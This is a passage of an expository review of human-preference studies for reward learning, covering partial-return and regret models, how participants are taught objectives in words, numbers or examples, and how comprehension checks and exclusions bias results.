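The two rules introduced earlier are partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip, and regret, its shortfall from the best possible driving. When every move has a certain result, as on this map, the formula for regret is:

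$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

Here V* is the most the van can still earn from a given square. Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination on ordinary road. It can make nine moves at a cost of 1 each and then earn 50, so its starting square is worth 41. One clip shows it driving three moves towards the destination, and another shows it driving three moves away:

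| Clip | Partial return | Value of start | Value of end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 41 | 44 | 0 |
| Three moves away from it | −3 | 41 | 38 | 6 |

A person who judges by partial return has no reason to prefer either clip, but one who judges by regret prefers the first. With β = 1, the logistic rule predicts that she will pick it more than 99 percent of the time.

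*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from comparisons of clips, points out that most preference learners nevertheless assume partial return. Partial return is much easier to compute, because a learner that assumes regret must at least approximate the best possible driving for every reward function it considers.

But regret has a theoretical advantage, because it removes two of the ambiguities described earlier. One involved a gamble in which the loss was 10 and the win might be worth 9 or 11. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble to the safe action if the win is worth 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action if the win is worth 9, so her choices show which action is better. The other involved adding a constant to every reward, which can change which moves are best. When it does, her choices change too. Knox and colleagues prove that an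 unlimited set of regret-based choices is always enough to identify the best behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake.

They also checked how much this matters with limited data, using simulated people on 100 random maps. With 30 comparisons, the learner drove near-optimally on 83 maps when it and the simulated person both used regret, and on 73 when both used partial return.

### Which rule people followed

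To find out which rule better describes real people, the researchers computed every clip's partial return and regret from the true rewards. They fitted only an overall scale, which has the same effect as β, and measured how well each rule predicted answers not used in the fitting. They used cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a rule assigns to people's actual answers. Lower is better, and giving each clip a 50 percent chance scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57.

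The gap is consistent with people caring about where the van ends up, but neither rule predicts individual answers very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the chosen clip a probability of about 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. These percentages make both rules look slightly worse than they are, because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any rule. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the two rules disagree. This helps distinguish the rules, but it means the losses don't show how well either would predict choices between ordinary clips.

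A third model gives a better idea of what people were doing by fitting separate weights to the rewards within the clip, the value of the square where it ends and the value of the square where it starts. Pure partial return would give weights of 1, 0 and 0, while pure regret would give 1, 1 and −1. The fitted weights were 1, 0.94 and −0.53, with a loss of 0.55. So people counted where the van ended up almost as much as regret implies, but corrected for where it started only about half as much. They would tend to overrate clips that began near the destination.

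This comparison is possible only because the experimenter knows the reward function. Suppose nobody knew it, and a participant preferred the clip in which the van drives towards the destination. She might dislike each move equally and judge by regret. Or she might judge by partial return, with a different reward function that gives 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away. The clips would then total 0 and −6, and the logistic rule would predict exactly the same choices in both cases.

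The same substitution works for any reward function. A learner that assumes partial return can explain regret-based choices perfectly by treating the regret of each move as a negative reward. Knox and others showed in 2024 that such a learner does learn this substitute. The substitute may work well on the original map, but unlike the true rewards, it becomes wrong if the destination moves, because it rewards driving towards the old one.

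In the van study, the researchers could reject the alternative explanation because they had taught participants that every move costs a dollar. The rejection holds only if participants adopted that objective. Someone who likes to see a van make progress would look like someone who judges by regret. The instructions and practice drives make this less likely, but they don't rule it out.

Knox and colleagues also trained a learner on the human answers under each assumption. Both versions drove nearly perfectly when trained on all the data, but the regret version did so more often with training sets of about 18 to 90 answers.

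Even this comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected about a fifth of the data solely to help it. On the first 1,437 answers, the partial-return version scored −12.7 and the regret version scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. In those first pairs, both clips always contained the same number of ordinary moves, so under partial return it was impossible to tell from the answers whether moving costs money or earns it. The later pairs included clips in which the trip ended early, and removing just those pairs brought the score back down to −12.7. Anyone testing a partial-return learner on trips of varying length should include such pairs from the start.

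### Changing the answers without changing the reward

If people can judge clips in more than one way, the experimenter may be able to influence which one they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two others, tests this. It first appeared in 2025, and the April 2026 version reports five experiments. In each, the researchers taught every group the same reward function, then varied the display, the training or the wording of the question.

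For each rule, the table gives the share of answers that picked the clip the rule ranks higher. The "expected return" rule matters only when moves have uncertain results.

| What changed | Rule encouraged | People (changed / control) | Agreement in control group | Agreement after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
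| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with random tunnels | Expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
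| Question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The researchers showed one group the partial return of each clip and another group its regret, under the plainer name "opportunity cost". They did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but agreement with the displayed rule still rose by 20 points or more. This shows that people readily use a number they are shown. Displaying the numbers isn't a practical way to collect preferences, though, since someone who can display the true reward doesn't need to learn it.

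The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups judged different pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46 percent of the data in the partial-return group and 41 percent in the regret group, but only 21 percent in the control group. If those pairs were easier to judge, part of the increase came from the pairs rather than the display. The training and question experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

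In this experiment, the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far". The regret group learned to add to this the most the van could still earn, which gave the "biggest possible final score". Both clips in a pair started from the same square, so ranking them by this total is the same as ranking them by regret. Participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and the researchers warned them against using the other group's rule.

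Agreement rose by 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret. But the groups also answered different questions after the training. During the real questions, the trained participants had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, while the control group had to say which path they preferred. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of training people and asking them to apply what they learned.

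Training could also have helped participants learn the rewards better, and not just the rule. The researchers argue that this effect was probably small, because a group that only understood the rewards better should match both rules better. The partial-return group matched regret less well than the control group did. But the regret group matched partial return slightly better than the control group did, so better understanding of the rewards may explain some of its smaller gain.

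On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, which suggests that people can follow a rule they only partly agree with.

The learner that assumed partial return often did poorly even on answers from people trained to use it. The researchers suspected that the data had too few clips of the van reaching the destination early. Adding 50 pairs with such clips, answered by a program, improved the results for every group. So a learner can fail even when people choose as it assumes, if the questions leave out information it needs.

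Training people on the true reward has the same practical problem as displaying it. The researchers therefore trained another set of participants on the van task and then switched them to a new one, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth. The new task had different rewards, including −5 for an ordinary move and −15 for a move through an asteroid field. Partial-return training carried over to the new task, where agreement was 26 points higher than in the control group. Regret training had no effect.

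The researchers attribute this to mental effort. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the score lower (4.6 against 6.0). The regret group also agreed more with their rule (6.6 against 4.8), so they don't seem to have rejected it. But 2.4 is still close to the "very easy" end of the scale, which doesn't suggest exhaustion.

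A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that agreement had little room to improve. The control group already matched regret 72.9 percent of the time, and even on the original van task, training raised agreement only to 75.4 percent. Ten people per group is too few to detect a gain of two or three points. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, which seems worth trying because untrained people already match regret fairly closely.

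The easiest change is to the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference.

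The 10-point change is weaker evidence than its significance test suggests. The test treats each answer as independent, but the answers came from nine people per group, and one person's answers tend to resemble one another. If two of the nine had gone from 55 percent agreement to 100 percent, the group average would have risen by the same 10 points. The effects of partial-return training are more convincing because they are more than twice as large and appeared in two experiments.

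Every move on the original map has a predictable result, so a good decision never leads to a bad outcome. The last experiment added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good bet only when the van is far from its destination.

Suppose the van's expected return is 41 and its best move is to enter a tunnel. It enters, comes out where a sheep is standing, and loses 50. The regret is 0 because the van made the best move. The change in expected return is −91, from 41 to −50. Someone can reasonably prefer or reject this clip, depending on whether she judges the decision or the result.

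The researchers tried to direct people towards results by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this question nor the one about decision-making significantly increased agreement with its intended rule. But answers to the first question fitted regret significantly better than the control group's answers did, which nobody had intended. The four authors had chosen the original wordings by voting on which ones seemed most likely to work. This suggests that researchers should test a question on participants before relying on their own sense of what it means.

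### One reward, several ways of choosing

Teaching participants a reward function therefore does not tell them how to choose between clips. The van's dollar values tell them what the outcomes are worth, but not whether to judge a clip by what happened in it, where it led or how sensible the driving was. Participants will decide this for themselves, influenced by the screen and the question.

This matters most in a study that compares learners. If one learner assumes partial return and another assumes regret, a question about immediate outcomes would favour the first, and a researcher could choose that wording without realising that it would determine the result. Asking people which clip they prefer is not entirely neutral either, because untrained people lean towards regret. The fairest approach is probably to test both learners on answers to that plain question, to see how they perform with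 people as they are, and then to test each on answers to a question that suits it, to see how well it could do with a better interface.

If the aim is to predict how a product will perform, the study should ask participants the same question the product asks its users. The shopkeeper's app asks which route she prefers, so participants who have spent half an hour learning to calculate "score so far" are a poor substitute for her.

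The effect of assuming the wrong rule also depends on which rule is wrongly assumed. Knox and colleagues had simulated people choose by one rule and gave their answers to a learner that assumed the other. Learners did better when they assumed partial return and the answers were based on regret than in the reverse case. Knox and colleagues did not see this as a worrying result for the regret learner, since real people don't seem to choose by partial return. But it is a reason to be careful about combining a regret learner with instructions that tell people to add up the rewards.

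All of this applies to tasks with several steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that most chatbot training treats a whole reply as a single decision, which effectively removes the differences between the rules. Those differences would return if raters compared parts of a long conversation or of an AI agent's multi-step task.

### What people expect the van to do next

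Regret also depends on the assumption that people judge the end of a clip by what a perfect driver could earn from there, but they may have a worse driver in mind. Suppose one clip ends one move from the destination, next to a sheep, and another ends four moves away on an empty road. With a perfect driver, the first position is worth 50 and the second 47. With a driver who has a one in five chance of hitting the sheep, the first is worth only 30. Two participants who have learned the same dollar values could therefore disagree about which clip is better because they imagine different drivers.

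*SP3O* addresses this with a rule between partial return and regret. It assumes that people look beyond the end of the clip, but imagine the driver they have been watching rather than a perfect one. People can get a sense of how that driver behaves from the clips, but they may have no idea what perfect driving looks like.

In a human study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025), participants' beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected their preferences. Simple interventions influenced those beliefs.

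Dandekar argues that people should not always assume a perfect driver, even though the training is supposed to produce one. If the trained agent will still make mistakes, people who assume perfection will approve of positions that it cannot handle, such as the square next to the sheep. The paper proves a limit on how much worse the final behaviour can be, based on how far people's beliefs are from an ideal set. In its simulated experiments, answers that assumed a perfect agent often led to worse results than answers based on other beliefs.

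An experimenter could use the van study's design to test this with people. They could teach everyone the same dollar values, show half of them a skilled driver and the other half a clumsy one, and then compare how much money the van makes after learning from each group.

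## Describing an objective in words or examples

Knox and colleagues spent much of their session teaching participants what the van earned. More often, researchers tell participants in a sentence or two what to want, choose weights that seem to match that description, and score the learner against those weights. This takes about a minute, but the participants never see the weights, so a learner can lose points for correctly learning what a participant took the description to mean.

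### Six questions about asphalt

In the user study of *CRED*, twenty-five people from a university campus compared pairs of robot routes, drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. In the tabletop task, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and the instructions were to avoid passing over electronics. In the navigation task, a delivery robot travelled through a network of streets, and the instructions were to avoid asphalt roads. Participants also learned that the robot could cross grass, but that such routes might be less energy efficient.

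The researchers' weights for the two tasks appear in a footnote:

| Task | Length | Surfaces or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | −1 | electronics −2, fruit −0.1, accessories −0.1 |
| Navigation | −1 | asphalt −5, grass −2, paved −0.1, concrete −0.1 |

Each participant tried three methods of choosing the questions, with six questions per task. The score was the correlation between the rewards that the learned weights and the researchers' weights gave to the same range of possible routes. The medians were:

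| Source of the routes in each question | Tabletop | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the learner's current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random routes on the tabletop.

Even participants who had memorised the weights would probably not have produced a perfect score in navigation. When simulated users answered from exact weights, CRED needed about 16 questions to learn the task, and its final accuracy was 0.906. So some of the shortfall comes from asking only six questions. The rest could come from how people chose, or from the difference between the instructions and the weights.

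### What the sentence leaves open

Under the researchers' weights, a metre of asphalt has a penalty of 6 (1 for the distance and 5 for the surface), and a metre of grass has a penalty of 3. A detour over grass is therefore better whenever it is less than twice as long as the asphalt route. The instructions, as the paper reports them, don't specify this trade-off.

A participant could reasonably take the warning about energy more seriously and give grass a weight of −4, so that it costs 5 per metre. Asphalt is still the worst surface, so these weights fit the same instructions. But they can reverse the choice between two routes:

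| Weight on grass | 100 m of asphalt | 150 m of grass | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the researchers') | −600 | −450 | Grass |
| −4 | −600 | −750 | Asphalt |

Someone else might treat "avoid asphalt" as a nearly absolute rule and accept 300 metres of grass to stay off 100 metres of asphalt. Under the researchers' weights, the penalty is 900 for the grass and 600 for the asphalt, so this participant gets the question wrong by following the instructions literally. The tabletop task has a similar gap between instructions and weights. Its reported instructions mention electronics but not length, although a unit of length carries half the penalty of a point above a laptop.

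This probably doesn't overturn CRED's results. If all five navigation features vary equally across the test routes, a learner that perfectly recovers the weights with −4 for grass still has a correlation of 0.96 with the researchers' weights. Differences in interpretation can't easily explain gaps as large as those between the three methods, especially since every participant used all three. But 0.96 is a high score for weights that send the robot down a different road. In a study where two methods score 0.95 and 0.97, the higher-scoring method may be the one that happened to match the researchers' interpretation.

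This problem may affect better learners more. Once a learner has inferred that asphalt is bad, the most informative questions are about close trade-offs, such as a short asphalt road against a long detour over grass. The instructions don't specify how much farther to travel to avoid asphalt, so participants have to make up an exchange rate. A learner that is good at finding such questions will learn more about the made-up rate, and its score will fall if that rate differs from the researchers'.

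Vague instructions also make it hard to tell who adopted the objective. The paper suggests that a few outliers in the tabletop task may be participants who didn't follow the instructions. That may be right, but someone who followed the instructions with different rates in mind could also produce an unusual score.

The easiest remedy is to state the rate of trade-off, for example by telling participants that avoiding asphalt is worth going up to twice as far over grass. Researchers who want to keep the instructions vague, perhaps because real users are vague, can use several sets of weights that fit the instructions and report whether the ranking of methods changes from one set to another. They can also restrict the test to pairs of routes that all the sets rank the same way.

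### What examples add

Merker and colleagues gave their 12 participants examples as well as words. A robot arm was learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table, and the researchers told participants that the mug should stay upright and low over the table and that the robot should keep its distance from the laptop and the person. The researchers repeated these four aims before each of four conditions and showed three example trajectories chosen under the true reward. Participants then answered ten comparisons on each of two tasks.

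In each task, the robot had already learned from a simulated teacher who neglected either the laptop or the person. The experiment compared two changes, alone and combined, with a condition that had neither. One change was to discard what the robot had inferred about the neglected feature before it asked its questions. The other was to tell participants which feature the robot was uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The score was the average true reward of the trajectories that the learner ranked highest, rescaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. Each change improved the score significantly, and the two together worked best.

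Like "avoid asphalt", the four aims specify what the robot should prefer but not how strongly. They don't settle whether it should pass close to the laptop or close to the person when it can't avoid both. Examples can settle such trade-offs. Suppose a participant in the navigation task sees the robot choose 150 metres of grass over 100 metres of asphalt. She can infer that the penalty for a metre of grass is less than two-thirds of the penalty for a metre of asphalt, which rules out the weight of −4. If she then sees the robot choose 100 metres of asphalt over 250 metres of grass, she knows that the ratio is also more than two-fifths, a range that includes the researchers' figure of one half.

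Example trajectories can show a participant how to trade one aim against another only if the aims conflict and she also sees the route that the robot rejected. A trajectory that keeps the mug upright, low and far from everything looks good whatever the trade-off rates are. Four aims also involve three independent rates, so setting an upper and a lower limit on each in this way would take six examples. Participants who see three trajectories without the rejected alternatives probably learn what good behaviour looks like but not much about trade-offs.

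Examples also require the participant to infer a reward function from behaviour, as the robot must, and she can make the same mistakes. If all three example trajectories happen to pass to the left of the laptop, she may conclude that the objective is to keep left. Telling her to stay away from the laptop prevents that error. Words and examples therefore work better together, because the words identify the features and the examples show how much each one counts.

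Participants found the comparisons easier when they were asked to focus on one feature, but one was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another liked balancing the features. These reactions are reasonable, because the request partly changes the assigned objective. All four aims were supposed to count, and the request gave one of them more weight, by an unspecified amount. The learner, however, was built on the assumption that participants ignored the other features completely.

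The request can also make the answer obvious. If a participant has read that the robot should stay away from the laptop and that she should focus on the laptop, she only has to pick the trajectory that is farther from it. The improvement in the score is real, but it may be smaller for people with their own preferences, who have no stated aim to guide them. In the paper's simulations, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, scores in the conditions with an explanation peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

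### Giving participants the numbers

Researchers can avoid the gap between words and weights by showing participants the weights. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained 36 online participants to read reward functions and calculate how tasty a mushroom was. The mushrooms had six features, such as colour and smell, which the reward functions weighted from −2 to 2. Each participant answered 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms, five for each of six reward functions.

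One group only chose the better mushroom. A second group also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The researchers scored each learner by the probability it gave to the truly best mushroom. Learners did best with the third group's answers, especially when few features affected the reward.

Here the participants and the scorer used the same numbers, so the scorer could correctly identify wrong answers. The drawback is that participants were doing arithmetic and could read off which features mattered from the reward function, while a real forager may never have thought about it. Peng and colleagues found that the third group was not significantly more frustrated than the group that only chose mushrooms. This is weak evidence that real users would find such questions easy, and with 12 people per group, the study could also have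 missed a moderate difference.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) also gave people exact weights, but asked them to express those weights in words. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers played a flight-booking game. The customer in each pair saw eight weights, chosen at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, for things like price, airline and number of stops. In the instructions, the researchers called these "fake" preferences and asked the customer to pretend they were real.

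The customer described which of three flights she wanted, and her partner, who couldn't see the weights, tried to book it. In later rounds with the same weights, the partner could book without asking. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. Workers received $4 for half an hour plus 20 cents for every 25 points. The study therefore combined instruction with payment. The customer's bonus depended on whether her partner understood her, so she had a reason to communicate her assigned preferences well even if she didn't care about them.

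A learner then estimated the weights from what the customers had written. The researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the estimated and true weights gave the same flight the highest score. The full model's weights matched on 59.1 percent of the sets, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A learner that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would have scored about 60 percent. The researchers also measured the distance between the estimated and true weights, which doesn't depend on the choice of flights.

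The customers knew their weights exactly, but they left much of that information out of what they wrote. "Anything but american" expresses a strong dislike, but not how much more the customer would pay for another airline. Lin and colleagues note that trade-offs stayed ambiguous even when customers tried to describe everything they wanted.

CRED's instructions also leave out the rates, but they do so before participants have answered anything, so it is unclear what the learner should have recovered. In the flight study, the true preferences are exact, and information is lost when the customer describes them. A real booking assistant would face the same difficulty, so the score should reflect it.

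The 59.1 percent is probably optimistic for ordinary customers, because the researchers tested the learner on the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. The random weights also made the task harder, because some customers had to want expensive flights or more stops, so a learner couldn't do well just by guessing that people like cheap, direct ones. These preferences may also be harder to act out convincingly. The paper proposes studying people's real preferences next.

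### A house only the participant can see

Some objectives are easy to show but too complicated to describe in a sentence or a table. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had 16 people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Each participant saw a randomly chosen house as a translucent blueprint overlaid on the game world. An AI assistant could also place and break blocks. It could watch the participant build, but it couldn't see the blueprint.

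The participants built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with each of two AI assistants, and once with an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied between participants. Everyone received a $20 gift card regardless of the result.

The reward was 1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect one. Every block counts equally, so a participant with the blueprint doesn't have to guess how much one block is worth relative to another. The blueprint can also specify any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals, and the researchers can see from the building whether the participant is pursuing the specified one.

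The researchers judged the assistants by how many blocks participants had to place or break, relative to building alone, and by how helpful participants rated them on a five-point scale. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant. They rated it 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

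These scores measure how much the assistant helped, which is only indirect evidence that it worked out the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the particular house, while adding the final decorations requires specific information. Counting correct blocks separately for foundations and decorations would show how much of the help depended on learning what this participant wanted.

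The blueprint also specifies only the finished house, not how much participants should value saving effort. With a flat payment, someone who enjoys building may not want an assistant to do it for her. Helpfulness ratings can reflect this preference, but the block count can't.

### Playing a customer

Chatbot studies usually replace the blueprint with a short profile to act out. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each participant read an instruction with the customer's goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and then chatted with an AI agent that could look up and change the company's records.

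In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an automatic check counted the agent as successful only if the final database was identical to a single correct outcome and the agent's messages contained all the information the task called for. Participants also filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and what the conversation was like.

Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic check had little relation to the quality people perceived. One reason is that, as in the asphalt example, the check accepts only one solution when the customer's problem may have several acceptable ones. The check also doesn't distinguish between completing a request and correctly explaining that company policy forbids it. Later audits found errors in some of the tasks and rewards, so mistakes in the assigned truth may explain part of the disagreement.

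The survey also asked about things nobody had assigned, such as efficiency and whether the agent seemed human. A participant can act out wanting a flight to Seattle, but how many questions she will put up with is her own preference. The two measures should therefore disagree somewhat, and the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

People playing customers behaved quite differently from language models given the same instructions. The models tended to provide all the information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. This is a good reason to assign participants only a goal and leave their manner out of the profile.

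*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) makes the same separation for simulated customers, keeping the task fixed while varying the customer's tone, pace and willingness to share information. In a human study, participants naturally vary in these ways, unless the profile is so detailed that they copy it into the chat.

### Choosing a format

The choice depends mainly on how exact the ground truth needs to be. Participants need the numbers if researchers want to judge whether individual answers are right or to compare theories of how people choose. A table works well for a handful of features, especially if participants can keep it in view. With many features, answers come to depend on participants' arithmetic and patience.

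One sentence is enough to describe the objective when one aim matters far more than the rest, or when the study compares learners that differ by a wide margin. A sentence is quick to give, and participants respond more as they would to a real request. The researchers should then claim only what the sentence determines. With "Avoid asphalt", they can test whether the robot learned that asphalt is bad, but not whether the penalty for grass should be 3 or 5.

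Examples are most useful for objectives that people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as a smooth movement or a comfortable distance from a person. They can also convey rates to participants who would find a table off-putting. The examples should include hard choices and show the rejected option. They should also differ from the questions participants will answer later, so that participants can't do well just by remembering which picture was right.

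Practice takes the most time. The drives in the van study let participants feel the consequences of a bad route, and the first build in Minecraft got people used to the controls and the house. Practice with feedback can also expose a misunderstanding before it affects the data. But feedback requires a rule for which answer is better, and participants may learn that rule along with the objective.

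For a typical study with a few dozen participants and a handful of features, a sensible default is to give participants a sentence stating the main rates, two examples in which the aims conflict, and a few practice questions. In the navigation task, researchers would tell people that grass is half as bad as asphalt, show them one detour worth taking and one that is too long, and let them try a few routes. This would add perhaps five minutes to the session and give the researchers a much better reason to treat the weights they assigned as what the participants wanted.

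## Checking that participants understood and adopted the objective

Even the van study's careful teaching failed with many participants. Knox and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had completed at least 100 jobs with an approval rating of 99 percent or more. Of the 143 participants, 58 failed a survey about the task. Another 35 passed but at some point preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50 participants.

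The later experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used similar checks on workers from Prolific, another online marketplace. The training experiment lost 19 of 49 participants, and the question-wording experiment lost 33 of 60. With losses this large, the exclusion criteria can affect the result as much as the choice of learner.

### What the checks catch and miss

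Participants in the first study took the seven-question survey after judging the clips. One question asked for the goal of the task, and four asked what happens when the van runs into a house, a sheep or a roadblock, or enters the brick area. The last two asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering the brick area is ever a good choice. Both are good choices if the way around costs more. A fully correct answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 4.5. They chose that cut-off from a histogram of the scores, trying to balance high standards against keeping enough data.

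None of the seven questions requires a participant to give an amount. She could answer them all correctly without remembering whether a sheep costs $5 or $50, although the researchers later compared her choices with the exact figures.

A participant could also pass while believing that hitting a roadblock ends the trip, which is one of the wrong options. If she gets everything else right, she scores 6 and stays in the study. When she is ten moves from the destination and the rest of the trip is worth $41, she would see a $1 roadblock as a loss of more than $40. A learner trained on her choices would correctly infer that she hates roadblocks, but the researchers would count that inference as an error.

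The sheep check tests choices rather than knowledge, so it can also catch people who know the rules but have stopped paying attention. However, participants failed it if they gave a single wrong answer. A careful participant who presses the wrong key 2 percent of the time has a 2 percent chance of failing if she sees one of the check's pairs, and 18 percent if she sees ten. Each participant judged a random selection of pairs, so some had more chances to fail than others. Of the 85 people who had passed the survey, 35 failed this check. Slips at that rate would explain so many failures only if each person had seen about 26 of the check's pairs, more than half the session.

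Everyone who remained had therefore answered every sheep pair correctly. Keeping those pairs in the data raises the measured agreement with any sensible rule, because the researchers have removed everyone who disagreed on them. Researchers shouldn't use the same pairs both to select participants and to score their choices.

The check may also explain a result that surprised Knox and colleagues. They added to each of their preference models a fixed chance that a person answers at random, which the 2017 study of human preferences had set at 10 percent, but this did not improve the fit of any model. Guessing shows up most clearly as wrong answers to easy questions, and the researchers had already removed everyone who gave a wrong answer to the easiest ones. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the remaining participants never guessed.

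### How guessing distorts the result

Without any exclusions, guessing can look like something else. If 30 percent of participants answer at random and the rest are right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$$

A researcher who sees only the 78 percent may conclude that people's preferences are noisy. If she scores a learner by how many of these answers it predicts, she may conclude that the learner is weak, although even a perfect learner would be right only 78 percent of the time.

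Each participant's score is worth plotting before fitting a model, because the plot can show whether some participants were guessing. With 50 questions, the guessers get about 25 right and the others about 45, and almost nobody scores near the average of 39. If everyone had a 78 percent chance of answering each question correctly, most scores would be close to 39.

Guessing also biases the trade-offs that a learner infers. The shopkeeper's weights were −1 for a minute and −3 for a crossing. Suppose 70 percent of participants adopt those weights and choose by the logistic rule with β = 1, while 30 percent guess:

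| Difference between the routes | Adopters who pick the better route | All participants who pick it |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 73% | 66% |
| One crossing | 95% | 82% |

A learner that fits the logistic rule to all the answers estimates that avoiding a crossing is worth 2.2 minutes, when the true figure is 3. Guessing pulls both percentages towards 50, but affects the stronger preference more. The robot would not take a detour of two and a half minutes that participants had learned to accept. Collecting more answers from the same mix of people would only make the learner more confident in the wrong number.

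### Who is left after exclusion

Excluding the guessers fixes this problem, but the people who remain may be unlike the people the study is meant to represent.

Excluding participants who never understood the assigned objective removes a source of error that a real shopkeeper wouldn't have, because she already knows what she wants. But she may well be tired or in a hurry when she taps a route, so excluding careless participants removes people like her. A comprehension survey excludes some participants of both kinds, since careful readers are more likely to learn the rules and to choose consistently. The 50 people who remained in the van study probably made fewer errors than ordinary users would, so a learner tested on their answers may need more data in practice than the study suggests.

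The survey may also have favoured regret over partial return. It asked whether hitting a roadblock is ever a good idea, and it asked a similar question about brick. People who think beyond the immediate penalty are more likely to answer both correctly, and people who judge by regret think ahead in this way while people who judge by partial return do not. The effect is probably small, because someone could miss both questions and still pass with a score of 5. Comparing the two rules on everyone's answers, including those of the people who failed, would be an easy way to check.

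Exclusions do more damage when they fall unevenly on the groups in an experiment:

| Experiment | Control group | Partial-return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 of 19 excluded | 9 of 19 | 1 of 11 |
| Question wording | 11 of 20 excluded | 9 of 18 | 13 of 22 |

In the wording experiment, all three groups had the same training and lost participants at similar rates. In the training experiment, the regret group lost almost nobody. This may be luck, though chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the regret and control groups only about one time in twenty. Or regret training, which has people work out how much the van can still earn, may have taught them the task itself better.

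The researchers replaced everyone they excluded. When a participant failed, they reopened that place with the same pairs to judge, and they randomly assigned new recruits to the open places until all were filled. This gave them ten people per group in the training experiment and kept the questions the same for every group.

However, replacing participants who fail doesn't make the groups comparable. It took 19 recruits to find ten who passed in the control group, but only 11 in the regret group. The control group therefore contained roughly the better half of its recruits, while the regret group contained nearly all of its own. If the weaker recruits in the regret group still chose less accurately after training, the experiment understated the effect of regret training.

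Researchers can estimate how much uneven exclusion matters. Ten of the 11 regret recruits passed, but at the control group's pass rate, only about six would have. So about four people in the regret group probably passed only because of their training, assuming that the training never causes anyone to fail. The researchers can recompute the result without the four people who agreed least with the regret rule, and again without the four who agreed most. If regret training appears to help in both cases, uneven exclusion does not explain the result.

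Replacement is also slow when many people fail. In the wording experiment, the researchers had found only nine people in the regret group who passed when they began to worry that the pool of available workers had changed, so they settled for nine per group.

A better solution is to test comprehension before assigning people to groups, so that the assignment can't affect who passes. This would have been simple in the wording experiment, where all participants had the same session until the real questions began. In the training experiment, the researchers could have taught everyone the rewards, tested them, and only then taught two of the groups a rule.

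### When a mistake looks like a preference

Guessing shows up as inconsistent answers. But the participant who thinks that roadblocks end the trip would give the same answers if asked again, and nothing in her choices shows that she has misunderstood the task. Economists have argued for years about how often this kind of misunderstanding happens in their own experiments.

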